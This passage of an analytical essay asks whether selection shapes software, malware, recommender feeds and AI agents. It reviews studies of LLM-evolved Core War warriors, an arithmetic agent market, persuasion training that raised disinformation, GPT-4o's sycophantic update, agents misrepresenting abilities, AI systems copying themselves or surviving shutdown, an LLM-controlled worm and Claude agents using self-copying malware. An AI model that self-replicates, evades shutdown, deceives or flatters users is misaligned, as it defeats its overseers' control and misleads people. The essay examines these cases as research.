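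These numbers also help explain why the Word viruses produced so many variants. The software error changed the viruses unusually often, and their error-handling instructions made them unusually tolerant of those changes.

But ordinary software is not always this fragile. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random edits to 22 programs and found that 36.8% of the edited versions still passed all their tests. Weak tests explain only part of this, because between 21% and 30% of edits also passed in four simple sorting programs whose tests covered all the code.

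The difference arises partly because Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or instructions, so each piece remained valid, while accidental damage to a file is more likely to hit the middle of an instruction. A variant that passes the tests isn't necessarily useful. Of 35 such variants of one sorting program, 12 differed only in the spacing of their output. But some variants were useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each that passed the existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a test that revealed the planted bug.

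The Z80 experiments are another exception, since that processor's language was not designed for evolution. But the programs were only 16 or 32 bytes long, and in the 2024 version the simulator redirected any attempt to use memory outside the two paired programs. On a real computer, such an attempt can crash the program. An environment that tolerates such errors can therefore partly make up for a fragile language.

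### When a language model writes the variation

A language model has learned from a great deal of code which changes to a program are likely to work. It can therefore produce a much larger share of variants that run than random mutation does, even in a language where most random changes break the program.

Core War is a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer, and the last one running wins. Ray used its language as an example of an instruction set that is larger than it looks, and the game now offers a way to test how programs evolve. Earlier attempts to evolve warriors mostly succeeded only in small versions of the game. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write warriors and revise them repeatedly. A separate program ran the battles and kept the best warrior of each behavioural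 type.

Without selection, the model did poorly. A warrior it wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents on average, and taking the best of eight attempts against each opponent raised this to only 22.1%. After 1,000 rounds of revision and selection against each opponent, the selected warriors together beat 89.1% of the opponents. However, each one was specialized, and on average beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human-written warriors.

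The researchers then made each new warrior compete against its predecessors as well, which produced more versatile programs. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors became slightly more alike in how they performed against human-written opponents, but their code remained just as varied. Selection evidently acted on the programs' behavior, which many different pieces of code could produce. This was breeder selection, because the researchers set the measure of success and used software to select which warriors to keep.

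Kumar and colleagues also got worse results, especially in later rounds, when they kept only the single best warrior at each stage instead of several behavioural types. So variation still has to be preserved even when a model supplies it. They argue that some prior knowledge is crucial in languages where most random changes break the program, and cite earlier work in which language models made the search orders of magnitude faster.

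In the invented table, a model that changed every copy, produced working code half the time and improved one working variant in 100 would produce about one improvement per 200 copies, instead of one per 330 billion. Random changes usually make a program worse, so the Price equation's term for change within variants is negative and sorting has to make up for it. If a model's changes improve programs on average, that term becomes positive, and the population can improve even if every variant leaves the same number of copies.

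That improvement would be closer to design than to selection, though selection can still act on designed variants. A language model could in principle give programs new functions as well as new appearances, without a programmer choosing each change. In Core War, the researchers' software did the copying, whereas an AI agent that spread on its own would have to copy itself and find a computer that could run a model.

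## Language-model agents in tests: a simulated market and self-copying

In October 2026 a team at three universities showed that selection can change a population of language-model agents. In that experiment, the researchers' software copied the agents. Other teams have tested whether agents can copy themselves.

### A market in arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

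Every agent started with 1,000 units of an invented currency and earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid only for wrong answers, at 500 units each. In the token market, they paid only for what they wrote, at one unit per token (a word or part of a word).

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The software then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's instructions with some variation. A new agent with the rewritten instructions replaced the bankrupt one.

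Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their instructions had access to the payment rules. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were never told whether they had been right, so they could not infer what earned payment.

Agents got 37% of the answers right in the first round. In the accuracy market, a right answer earned 100 units and a wrong one lost 400, so the average agent lost about 215 units a round. In the token market, the average answer was 309 tokens long and lost 209 units. At these rates, a typical agent in either market would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the accuracy market or keep its answers to 100 tokens in the token market.

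The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran ten neutral populations, in which no money changed hands and the software removed two agents at random each round. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds.

| Condition | Charge | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 500 units per wrong answer | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 1 unit per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
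| Neutral | None | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The model is much better at this kind of problem when it writes out the steps, so instructions that saved tokens also produced mistakes, even though no rule in the token market rewarded wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was similar in all three conditions. Selection therefore did not create the link between them, and accuracy fell as a correlated trait.

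The surviving instructions are in plain English, so the changes are easy to see. In the token market, some described the agent as "a silent calculator" or included the line "Silence is mandatory". Instructions in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations". Selection in the token market was probably still under way when the runs ended, because an answer of average length, 160 tokens, lost 60 units.

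### What the neutral populations add

A language model that rewrites a text may favour some changes over others, and this bias could change a population without selection. The neutral populations provide a test for it, because only luck decided which of their agents left copies. Their accuracy rose by 29 points. With only ten runs, that could be chance, but the model may also tend to make instructions longer and more careful whenever it rewrites them.

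If that tendency is real, the raw changes in accuracy misstate the effect of selection in both markets. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral populations, so selection would account for about half the rise. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral populations, so selection would have had to overcome a bias toward higher accuracy. These estimates are rough, because the model may alter short instructions differently from long ones.

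Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the increase in answer length in the accuracy market, where answers were not clearly longer than in the neutral populations.

An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes had no such control. In each generation, the better-performing half of the agents in a sharing game survived and gave advice to new ones. Cooperation rose among agents built on one model and fell among those built on another. The researchers acknowledged that biased changes in the agents' strategies, rather than selection, might explain the results.

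The neutral populations also show how much a founder's descendants can spread by luck alone. Each of the 20 founders began as 5% of the population, but by the last round the most successful founder's descendants made up 32% on average. In the token market, the most successful founder's descendants averaged 93%, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent came from one founder. Both replaced about the same number of agents per round, so faster turnover does not explain the difference.

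The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents did not trade, communicate or set prices. The researchers supplied the payment rules, the rewriting and the copying, so this was breeder selection, unlike Tierra, where the programs copied themselves. Companies could do much the same by hand if they tried different instructions for their agents, dropped the ones that lost money and copied the ones that earned it.

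The token market also had no customer who checked the answers. Suppose a market charged one unit per token and fined wrong answers. At the two markets' final averages, careful agents would pay 443 units for tokens and a fine on 6% of their answers, while terse agents would pay 160 units and a fine on 90%. The careful agents would do better once the fine exceeded about 337 units. The collapse in accuracy is therefore most relevant to work that customers cannot or do not check.

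### When approval is the measure

Some developers have trained models on approval, which is harder to define than a correct sum. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. The model being trained wrote two versions of each message. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variation, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

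The trained models became somewhat more persuasive. Qwen's social media posts had the best result, winning 57.5% of contests against the untrained version's posts, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou report this as an increase of 188.6%, which is accurate but makes a rise of about three percentage points sound larger.

They measured five kinds of harmful content in each of the two models. After training, the rate rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Many of the increases were small. For example, 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3%.

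The gain in persuasion also appeared when El and Zou tested product descriptions on people. Shown pairs of descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version, people preferred the trained version's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not repeat this test for elections or social media.

It is less certain that the competition for approval caused the harm. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches did no better than chance against the untrained version's, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Training may have made the model less truthful for some reason other than the audience's preferences. El and Zou's comparison of trained and untrained models cannot separate the two explanations. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would serve as a control, as the neutral populations did for the arithmetic market.

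The audience selected among messages, but no model multiplied or disappeared. Like YouTube's recommender when it trains on recent clicks, each model was a single system that learned.

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

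OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people pressed thumbs-up because an answer flattered them, the new reward selected directly for flattery.

The decision to launch is the more useful evidence about selection among versions of a model. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It released the update because of the users' reaction and later described that decision as "the wrong call". This is more direct evidence than YouTube's papers give, because OpenAI has stated that it gave favourable scores more weight than its testers'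 doubts.

This was one round of breeder selection, and OpenAI, the breeder, reversed it within days. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. YouTube had made a similar correction when it began using surveys alongside watch time. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the explanation but considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

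Pilgrim and colleagues describe two later studies, both from 2026, in which agents picked up harmful strategies without anyone retraining the model. Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In Tian's experiment, a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, which used the advice to coordinate their prices. The agents in both studies could act on information about how to succeed, so their behaviour is better described as learning than as selection. The agents in the arithmetic market had no such information, but the population still changed.

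### Tests of self-copying

A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files. An agent copies itself if it puts those files on another machine and starts the model there, or if it starts a second copy on the same machine.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves when prompted to. They also described cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, coped with missing software or hardware, or found a way to survive a shutdown command. The copies stayed in the test environment.

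In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow went further with a prototype worm controlled by a language model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how the worm spread from one machine through a test network, with its copies making further copies. The worm generated its own method of entering each machine. Its language model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and earlier researchers had dismissed models of that size as too weak for this task.

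About 37% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine and copy itself there succeeded. The worm could still spread because when one copy failed, others tried again. If attempts were independent, five attempts would include at least one success about 90% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because all the copies run on the same model and are likely to fail on the same machines.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that people may need to release defensive agents that act like white blood cells. The Toronto team has not released the worm's code, and the university is setting up a process to vet researchers who ask for it. Variants of Mirai spread after its code was published, which suggests why restricting access matters.

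SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. Three instances of the same Claude model had to convert a shared program into another programming language, but their objectives conflicted, and they used self-copying malware against one another. Anthropic designed the test to resemble behaviour it said it had already seen in real use.

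### Anthropic's report on AI worms

Large models run only in data centres, where their developers can shut them down. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether smaller models could spread across cheap household devices.

To test whether such devices could run a useful model at all, the researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that rate, an average first-round answer in the arithmetic market would take more than 13 minutes.

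Another test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open model to complete the whole process. Smaller open models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

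They expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, doubling every few days, whereas Mirai at first doubled about every 75 minutes. But a worm that carries its own model would have no central server for police to seize, and anyone can download the small models it would need.

Critics replied within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post quoted by Nolan. The missing login is the most serious objection, because a criminal could also launch an agent and tell it to spread, but a properly secured device might still keep it out.

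Anthropic had disclosed the missing login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) mentions that the tests left out some security steps, and Saxton notes that the report calls the results an upper bound. It also states, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Many household devices are insecure, as Kimwolf's spread showed, but these trials do not show that a small model could get into them unaided.

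Another objection is size. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert commenting on an earlier test in May 2026 said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not spread this way because it needs too much computing power. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. The television boxes counter the objection for small models, though only at a very low speed.

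Even a realistic test would not show how likely an outbreak is. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asks what AI companies' tests of hacking ability imply about the overall risk of cyberattacks, and finds few published risk models that could help answer this.

### Copying with and without selection

Copying alone is not selection. The table shows what people supplied in each test, and whether the copies differed, inherited their differences and competed.

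| Test | What people supplied | How copies differed | Inherited? | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | A test environment and a prompt to copy | No deliberate differences | No | None reported |
| Toronto worm | A vulnerable network, a starting machine and help with the copying step | Chance differences in reasoning | No | None reported |
| Claude agents in conflict | Three machines and conflicting objectives | Objectives | Not reported | Over a shared program |
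| Anthropic's eight machines | Machines without a login and an instruction to spread | Chance differences in reasoning | No | None reported |
| Anthropic's notes | A set-up task and a way to leave notes | Contents of the notes | Yes | None reported |

The Toronto worm's copies behaved differently because a language model's output is partly random. When one copy failed to enter a machine, another might generate different reasoning and succeed. But the successful copy passed on the same model, so its offspring were no more likely to succeed than any others, a limitation polymorphic viruses share.

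A worm controlled by a language model may also need less inherited variation than an ordinary worm. Mirai could infect new kinds of device only after someone changed its code. In Anthropic's tests, a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Identical copies of such a worm could therefore spread across very different devices, which would not be evidence that the worm had evolved.

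The test in which small models left notes for later copies comes closest to inheritance. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Later copies could use what earlier ones had learned, even though the model had not changed. In the Price equation, this improvement belongs to the term for change within lines of descent, unless copies with better notes also produced more offspring.

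Selection could raise the average success rate of self-copying agents even if no line of copies learned anything new. Suppose two lines start with equal numbers, and each copy tries to make one new copy per generation and passes on its notes unchanged. One line's notes give it a 45% chance of success and the other's give it 84%, so the lines grow by factors of 1.45 and 1.84 per generation. After five generations, the line with the better notes makes up about 77% of the population, and the average success rate has risen from 64.5% to about 75%. To detect this in a real test, researchers would have to record which notes each copy inherited and how many copies it made.

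## The cases compared

The table compares the cases by where their variation came from, what the copies inherited, what counted as success, who controlled the copying and what limited their spread.

| Case | Source of variation | What was inherited | What counted as success | Who controlled the copying | What checked the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's recommender | Engineers | Design of the previous version | Watch time, later combined with satisfaction | YouTube | Managers who rejected some high-scoring versions |
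| Facebook's and X's ranking | Engineers | Ranking formula and code | Responses such as comments and reshares | Each company | Staff objections and managers' decisions |
| Short-video feeds | Designers at rival companies | The idea, by imitation | Users' time | Each company in its own app, nobody across the industry | Limited hours in the day, India's ban, recent court cases |
| Conficker | Its author, until April 2009 | The whole program | Infected machines | The author, then nobody | Updates, cleaning and replacement of old machines |
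| PlugX worm | None known after release | The whole program | Infected machines | Its operators, then nobody | Clean-ups by French and American authorities |
| Mirai and its descendants | Many programmers | Published code, including its mistakes | Devices held | Each operator for one botnet, nobody for the code | Internet providers, rival botnets, police |
| Mutating viruses | Automatic disguises, rare accidents | The disguising routine, some accidental changes | Escaping scanners | Nobody | Antivirus programs, warnings in Word |
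| Tierra and Avida | Random copying errors | Mutated code | Speed of copying | The programs, under researchers' rules | Limited space in a simulated computer |
| Random-code experiments | Random starting code, mutation, programs rewriting each other | Code | Overwriting other programs | The programs, under researchers' rules | A fixed number of programs |
| Core War | A language model | Code | Winning battles | Researchers' software | A limited number of places for winners |
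| Arithmetic market | A language model | Written instructions | Staying solvent | Researchers' software | A fixed population of 20 |
| Self-copying agents | Chance differences in reasoning, notes in one test | The model, and notes in one test | Starting a working copy | The agents, once people had launched them | The edges of the test network |

The companies that run recommender feeds compete hard for the same hours of users' time and copy one another freely, but people write and choose every version. By contrast, the Conficker worm spread for years with nobody in charge, and nobody could withdraw the Mirai botnet's code, but programmers still wrote almost every useful change. Useful variation arose without a programmer only in closed experiments, where the designers also set the rules.

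No case outside the laboratory combines uncontrolled copying with useful variants that arise without a programmer, for practical reasons. A company that pays engineers to improve its software has good reason to keep control of it. Once a worm's author stops working on it, the worm rarely improves, because accidental changes are seldom useful. Mirai comes closest to this combination, but only because many programmers kept rewriting it.

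### Which cases meet Lewontin's conditions

Tierra, Avida, Core War and the arithmetic market meet all three conditions, and their researchers recorded enough to show it. Two cases outside the laboratory also meet them. Versions of YouTube's recommender differ, inherit most of their design, and survive or not depending on their test scores. Mirai's variants differed in which devices they could infect, passed those differences on, and sometimes grew because of them.

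Other cases don't meet every condition for selection. PlugX lacked new variation, as has Conficker since 2009. Polymorphic viruses and most of the self-copying agents varied, but their offspring didn't inherit the differences that helped.

Godfrey-Smith's scale of more and less Darwinian populations helps to rank the cases that pass. A review of his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three measures: how reliable inheritance is, how much a variant's success depends on its own properties, and smoothness. A case is smooth if a small change in a variant makes only a small difference to its success.

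Malware rates very high on inheritance but low on smoothness, because one wrong instruction can stop a program from running. A ranking formula is much smoother. If engineers change the weight on a predicted like by 1%, the order of the videos and the watch time shift only a little. This helps explain how YouTube could improve its recommender through many small gains, while no worm is known to have improved by accident.

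In Mirai's family and the short-video feeds, success depended less on the variants' own properties. Some botnets may have grown large because of an early start, and Meta could show Reels to everyone who already used Instagram. The review gives a similar example, a tune whose success owes much to its record company's access to distribution and advertising. Godfrey-Smith concludes that Darwinian models fit culture less well as power becomes more unequal.

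The spread of the short-video feed fits Lewontin's conditions most loosely. Meta rebuilt the idea in its own code, so the design passed between the companies but the software was not copied. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, this is oblique transmission, in which learners take traits from peers as well as parents. According to the entry, accounting for it requires radical revisions to traditional Darwinian models.

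The Price equation needs both the number of offspring something has and how closely they resemble it. Lewens argues in *Cultural Selection* that the two are hard to separate in culture. For example, Reels could be an imperfect offspring of TikTok or a change within Instagram.

Lewens also distinguishes the pattern of gradual improvement on earlier techniques from selection, which is only one process that can produce it. Conficker's first five months fit the pattern, but its developers designed the improvements. A series of ever better versions is therefore weak evidence of selection unless there is some record of the less successful versions.

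### Cases remembered because they spread

Such records are rare, because people write about technologies that succeeded. In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles* (2016), Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues complain of a "myopic focus on 'success stories'" in research on technology. They listed 3,575 car and truck models sold in the United States between 1896 and 2014, with the first and last year of each. Only 135 were still in production in 2014, so a history of the survivors would leave out 96% of the models.

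Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole population by its survivors, can make a trait look favoured when it isn't. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new apps use an addictive design, and that 2% of apps survive whether or not they use it. Of the 20 survivors, 18 are addictive, although the design made no difference to survival. If 5% of the other 100 apps survive, there are 18 addictive survivors and 5 others. Addictive apps still make up 78% of the survivors, but they made up 90% of the apps at the start, so selection has worked against them.

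Malware has the same problem. Schneier on Security's *Attack Trends* reported more than 1,000 new worms and viruses in the last six months of 2004, and hardly anyone remembers more than a handful of them. Someone who studies Slammer and Conficker to find the traits that made worms successful can't tell how many failed worms had the same traits.

The examples in the debate about AI risk are biased in a second way, because writers looking for a warning choose technologies that did harm. Competition may also have made spam filters more accurate or video calls more reliable, but writers don't cite these as threats. The closed experiments suffer less from either bias. For example, the Avida team also reported the populations in which the complex function never evolved.

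### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is an obvious counterexample to the argument by Hendrycks and his co-authors that platforms which refuse addictive designs lose out. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, described it in 2021 as one of the ten most visited websites in the world and stressed that it takes no advertising. It gets about 13 billion page views a month, according to an interview in Reboot's *Where Algorithmic Transparency Meets Community*. Wikipedia uses between 150 and 200 algorithmic models, but most assist human decisions. The foundation also limits the data it collects about readers, which would make it hard to build a feed like YouTube's.

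Wikipedia earns no advertising revenue by holding readers for longer. It depends on donations and volunteers, so holding attention, which earns YouTube money, was never strongly favoured on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is therefore good evidence that a large service can support itself without relying on attention, but weak evidence about what would happen to an advertising-funded service that gave up engagement ranking. It is also unclear whether Wikipedia competes with such services. List's comparison of Meta's rivals left out web browsers, through which people usually reach Wikipedia.

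Wikipedia is a survivor among eight early attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia. Hill (2011) compared them in *Almost Wikipedia* and told his audience that they had probably heard of only one. Nieman Lab lists the other seven, from Interpedia, which began in 1993, to GNUpedia in 2001. Five of those seven had closed or merged by the end of 2003, before Facebook existed, so engagement-ranked feeds did not drive them out. Hill thought the main difference was that Wikipedia attracted contributors, partly because it felt familiar. His evidence comes mostly from interviews with the projects' founders, who may not know why people stayed away, but it does cover the projects that failed.

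The Decoder's *A changing internet* reports that Wikipedia's page views recently fell by about 8% in a year, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to AI tools and social networks that show Wikipedia's content without sending people to the site. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, describes a University of Washington paper that found Google's AI summaries had cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes that measure. If the foundation is right, Wikipedia's text is spreading further while the site that produces it loses visitors, so whether Wikipedia is succeeding would depend on whether we count copies of its text or visits to its site.

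### Apps that failed despite an engaging format

Not every app that offered short videos succeeded. Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second looping videos, in 2013 and announced its closure in 2016. Vine relied mainly on accounts that users chose to follow, not on a personalised feed of strangers' videos like TikTok's. It also came before mobile data was as cheap as it is now. Either difference could explain why TikTok succeeded where Vine failed, and Vine's failure alone doesn't show which mattered.

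Facebook's Lasso is a more useful comparison. Facebook launched it as a separate app, similar to TikTok, in November 2018 and closed it in July 2020, though nobody had blocked it. A month later Instagram introduced Reels, which succeeded. The company and the format were much the same, but Reels started with Instagram's audience and creators. Lasso's failure suggests that an engaging format helps an app far less when it has few users, and that Reels owed much of its success to being part of Instagram.

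A failed app's features can survive in other products. Facebook dropped Lasso but used the same idea in Reels, so counting closed apps would exaggerate how badly the feature had done. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of failed apps that records how strongly each one was designed to maximise engagement. Without such a list, we cannot say whether addictive designs fail more or less often than others.

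### The decline of large Windows worms

The worms of the early 2000s spread among computers with few defences. Mikko (2013), in *One Decade Ago*, a post on F-Secure's blog, recalls that Windows XP in 2003 had no firewall switched on by default and no automatic updates. Microsoft changed this in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, which turned the firewall on in almost all configurations, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), a US government alert.

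Schneier on Security predicted increasingly complex worms in 2005. Instead there was a lull of about a year. A Microsoft manager quoted in eWeek's *Sasser* attributed it to the firewall, automatic updates and greater awareness. eWeek's *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?* attributes it mainly to firewalls, because many users still resisted updates. A firewall that is on by default also protects users who take no action.

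The lull came while the number of worm variants was rising. CRN's *Symantec* reports that the security company Symantec saw a sudden drop in activity by infected machines, which it thought Service Pack 2 had helped to cause, but also a dramatic increase in the number of worms aimed at Windows. The worms were spreading less because Microsoft had changed their environment by blocking the copying.

In the epidemic model used for Conficker, a worm can die out even if some machines remain exposed. If a share p of machines is protected, an infected machine can infect at most β(1 − p) others a day, and the worm dies out when this is less than the cleaning rate γ. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, protecting more than 80% of machines is enough. A worm ten times as fast, with β at 5, dies out only if more than 98% are protected.

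eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* called Sasser, from spring 2004, the last of the great network worms. Conficker proved that wrong in 2008, and WannaCry did so again in 2017, so large worms became rarer but did not disappear. Defences may not explain the whole lull either. Criminals may have turned to quieter malware that earned more money, and figures on worms alone cannot separate the two causes.

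A later change to Windows provides somewhat better evidence. In February 2011 Microsoft restricted Autorun, a feature that several worms relied on. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May, infections per scanned computer had fallen 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista compared with 2010. The announcement does not include figures for Windows 7, which would have been a useful comparison because it already had the restriction.

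Microsoft also linked the change to Conficker's decline, which it dated to the second quarter of 2011. According to a news report republished by Vulners, two other worms that spread the same way fell by 37% and 69%. A shared cause is plausible, but Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker had peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, so the restriction may have hastened a decline that had already begun.

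### What better evidence would look like

A proper test for selection requires a complete family tree. For every variant, including the failures, it should record the parent, the measured traits, how many copies the variant left and why it ended. Software ought to suit this kind of study because software leaves an unusually well-preserved fossil record, as *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (2015) points out.

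Closed experiments already come close. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025) notes that platforms for digital evolution usually record ancestry as they run. Pilgrim and colleagues published the instructions and transcripts of every agent in the arithmetic market, including those that went bankrupt. Anyone can therefore check that, of the 20 founding lines, an average of 5.1 survived in the accuracy market, 1.3 in the token market and 6.7 in the neutral populations.

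The largest record outside the laboratory comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and adapt each other's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models, including unpopular ones, with data on their parents, downloads and traits such as licence and language. Among about 320,000 pairs of parent and adapted model, 15% had different licences, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Adapted models also supported fewer languages than their parents, shifting towards English, and their documentation was about half as long.

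Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as a response to environmental pressures. But they also found that models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Developers were evidently changing models in the same direction. In the Price equation, this is change within lines of descent, which is a separate term from selection. To show selection for permissive licences, researchers would have to find that those licences caused models to leave more descendants. Laufer and colleagues also took the traits from the models' descriptions, which may not match how the models behave.

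Many model family trees have gaps. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry, and proposed recovering it from the models' parameters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also rebuilds trees, but assumes that no intermediate model is missing. If someone had deleted one, the method could count two rounds of change as one.

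*MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) arranges 103,883 malware samples from 538 families into a tree based on their similarity. The tree put closely related samples in the right order of appearance 87% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But it wrongly lists Bashlite among the descendants of Mirai, which came later and borrowed from Bashlite. The tree also gives each program only one parent, although programmers often combine code from several. Amalan and colleagues could distinguish some of these relationships by examining the code. The botnet MooBot had kept all of Mirai's attack functions and added new ones, whereas Bashlite shared only some other parts with Mirai.

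MalTree traces descent but does not measure how many machines each variant infected. Griffioen and Doerr's decoy devices measured infections but covered only a few months of 2018. Researchers who combined the two methods over several years could test whether variants with a particular trait left more descendants, and whether takedowns changed which traits survived.

Companies could produce the best evidence on feeds from records they probably already have. The records would need to show, for every A/B test, which earlier version each new one came from, its scores, how hostile or false the resulting feed was, and whether managers launched it. A company could also create something like a neutral population by sometimes choosing at random between two versions with equal scores. If feeds became more hostile under selection by score but not under random choice, that would be strong evidence that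 selecting by that score caused the increase.

Testing for competition between services requires a list of products that includes discontinued ones. Gjesfjeld and colleagues needed only the first and last years of each car model to show that the number of rival models explained the rise and fall of new ones better than oil prices or economic growth did. They did not record the cars' traits, so they could show that models competed but not which traits competition favoured. A similar list of apps, with launch and closure dates and a measure of how each app ranked its content, would show whether the addictive ones lasted longer.

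## What the cases say about future autonomous AI agents

Hendrycks's main concern is AI agents, and he uses older technologies to support a prediction about them. Hendrycks argues in four steps:

1. AI agents will vary, later agents will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will leave people with less choice over which kinds spread.
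3. Selection that people do not control tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential agents will therefore be selfish, and people may lose control of them.

He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often to the detriment of others. It doesn't require intention. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat the ant. He expects selfish AI agents to deceive, seek power and resist being switched off.

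The paper says only that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development. In lecture slides from the following year, Hendrycks (2024) was more definite, writing that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection". Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does and what people want it to do.

### Agents will probably meet Lewontin's conditions

Companies, armies and private users want different things from agents and will adapt general models to their own needs, so Hendrycks has good reason to expect variation. He defines inheritance so broadly that almost any line of products qualifies. An agent can inherit by copying an earlier one, by imitating its behaviour, or because its developers reuse an earlier agent's architecture or training data. The agents in the arithmetic market already met all three conditions for selection.

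But even if agents meet the conditions for selection, we can infer little about how much it will change them. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not say whether new variants will come from copying errors or from designers. If agents are like malware, they will get most of their useful variation from people or language models rather than from accidents, and selection may explain only part of any improvement.

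### How far competition weakens human choice

Hendrycks imagines a company whose agent writes advertisements. At first people check its work, but they stop after a year of making no corrections. The company then gives the agent vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire staff. Companies that refuse to do the same lose out to those that do.

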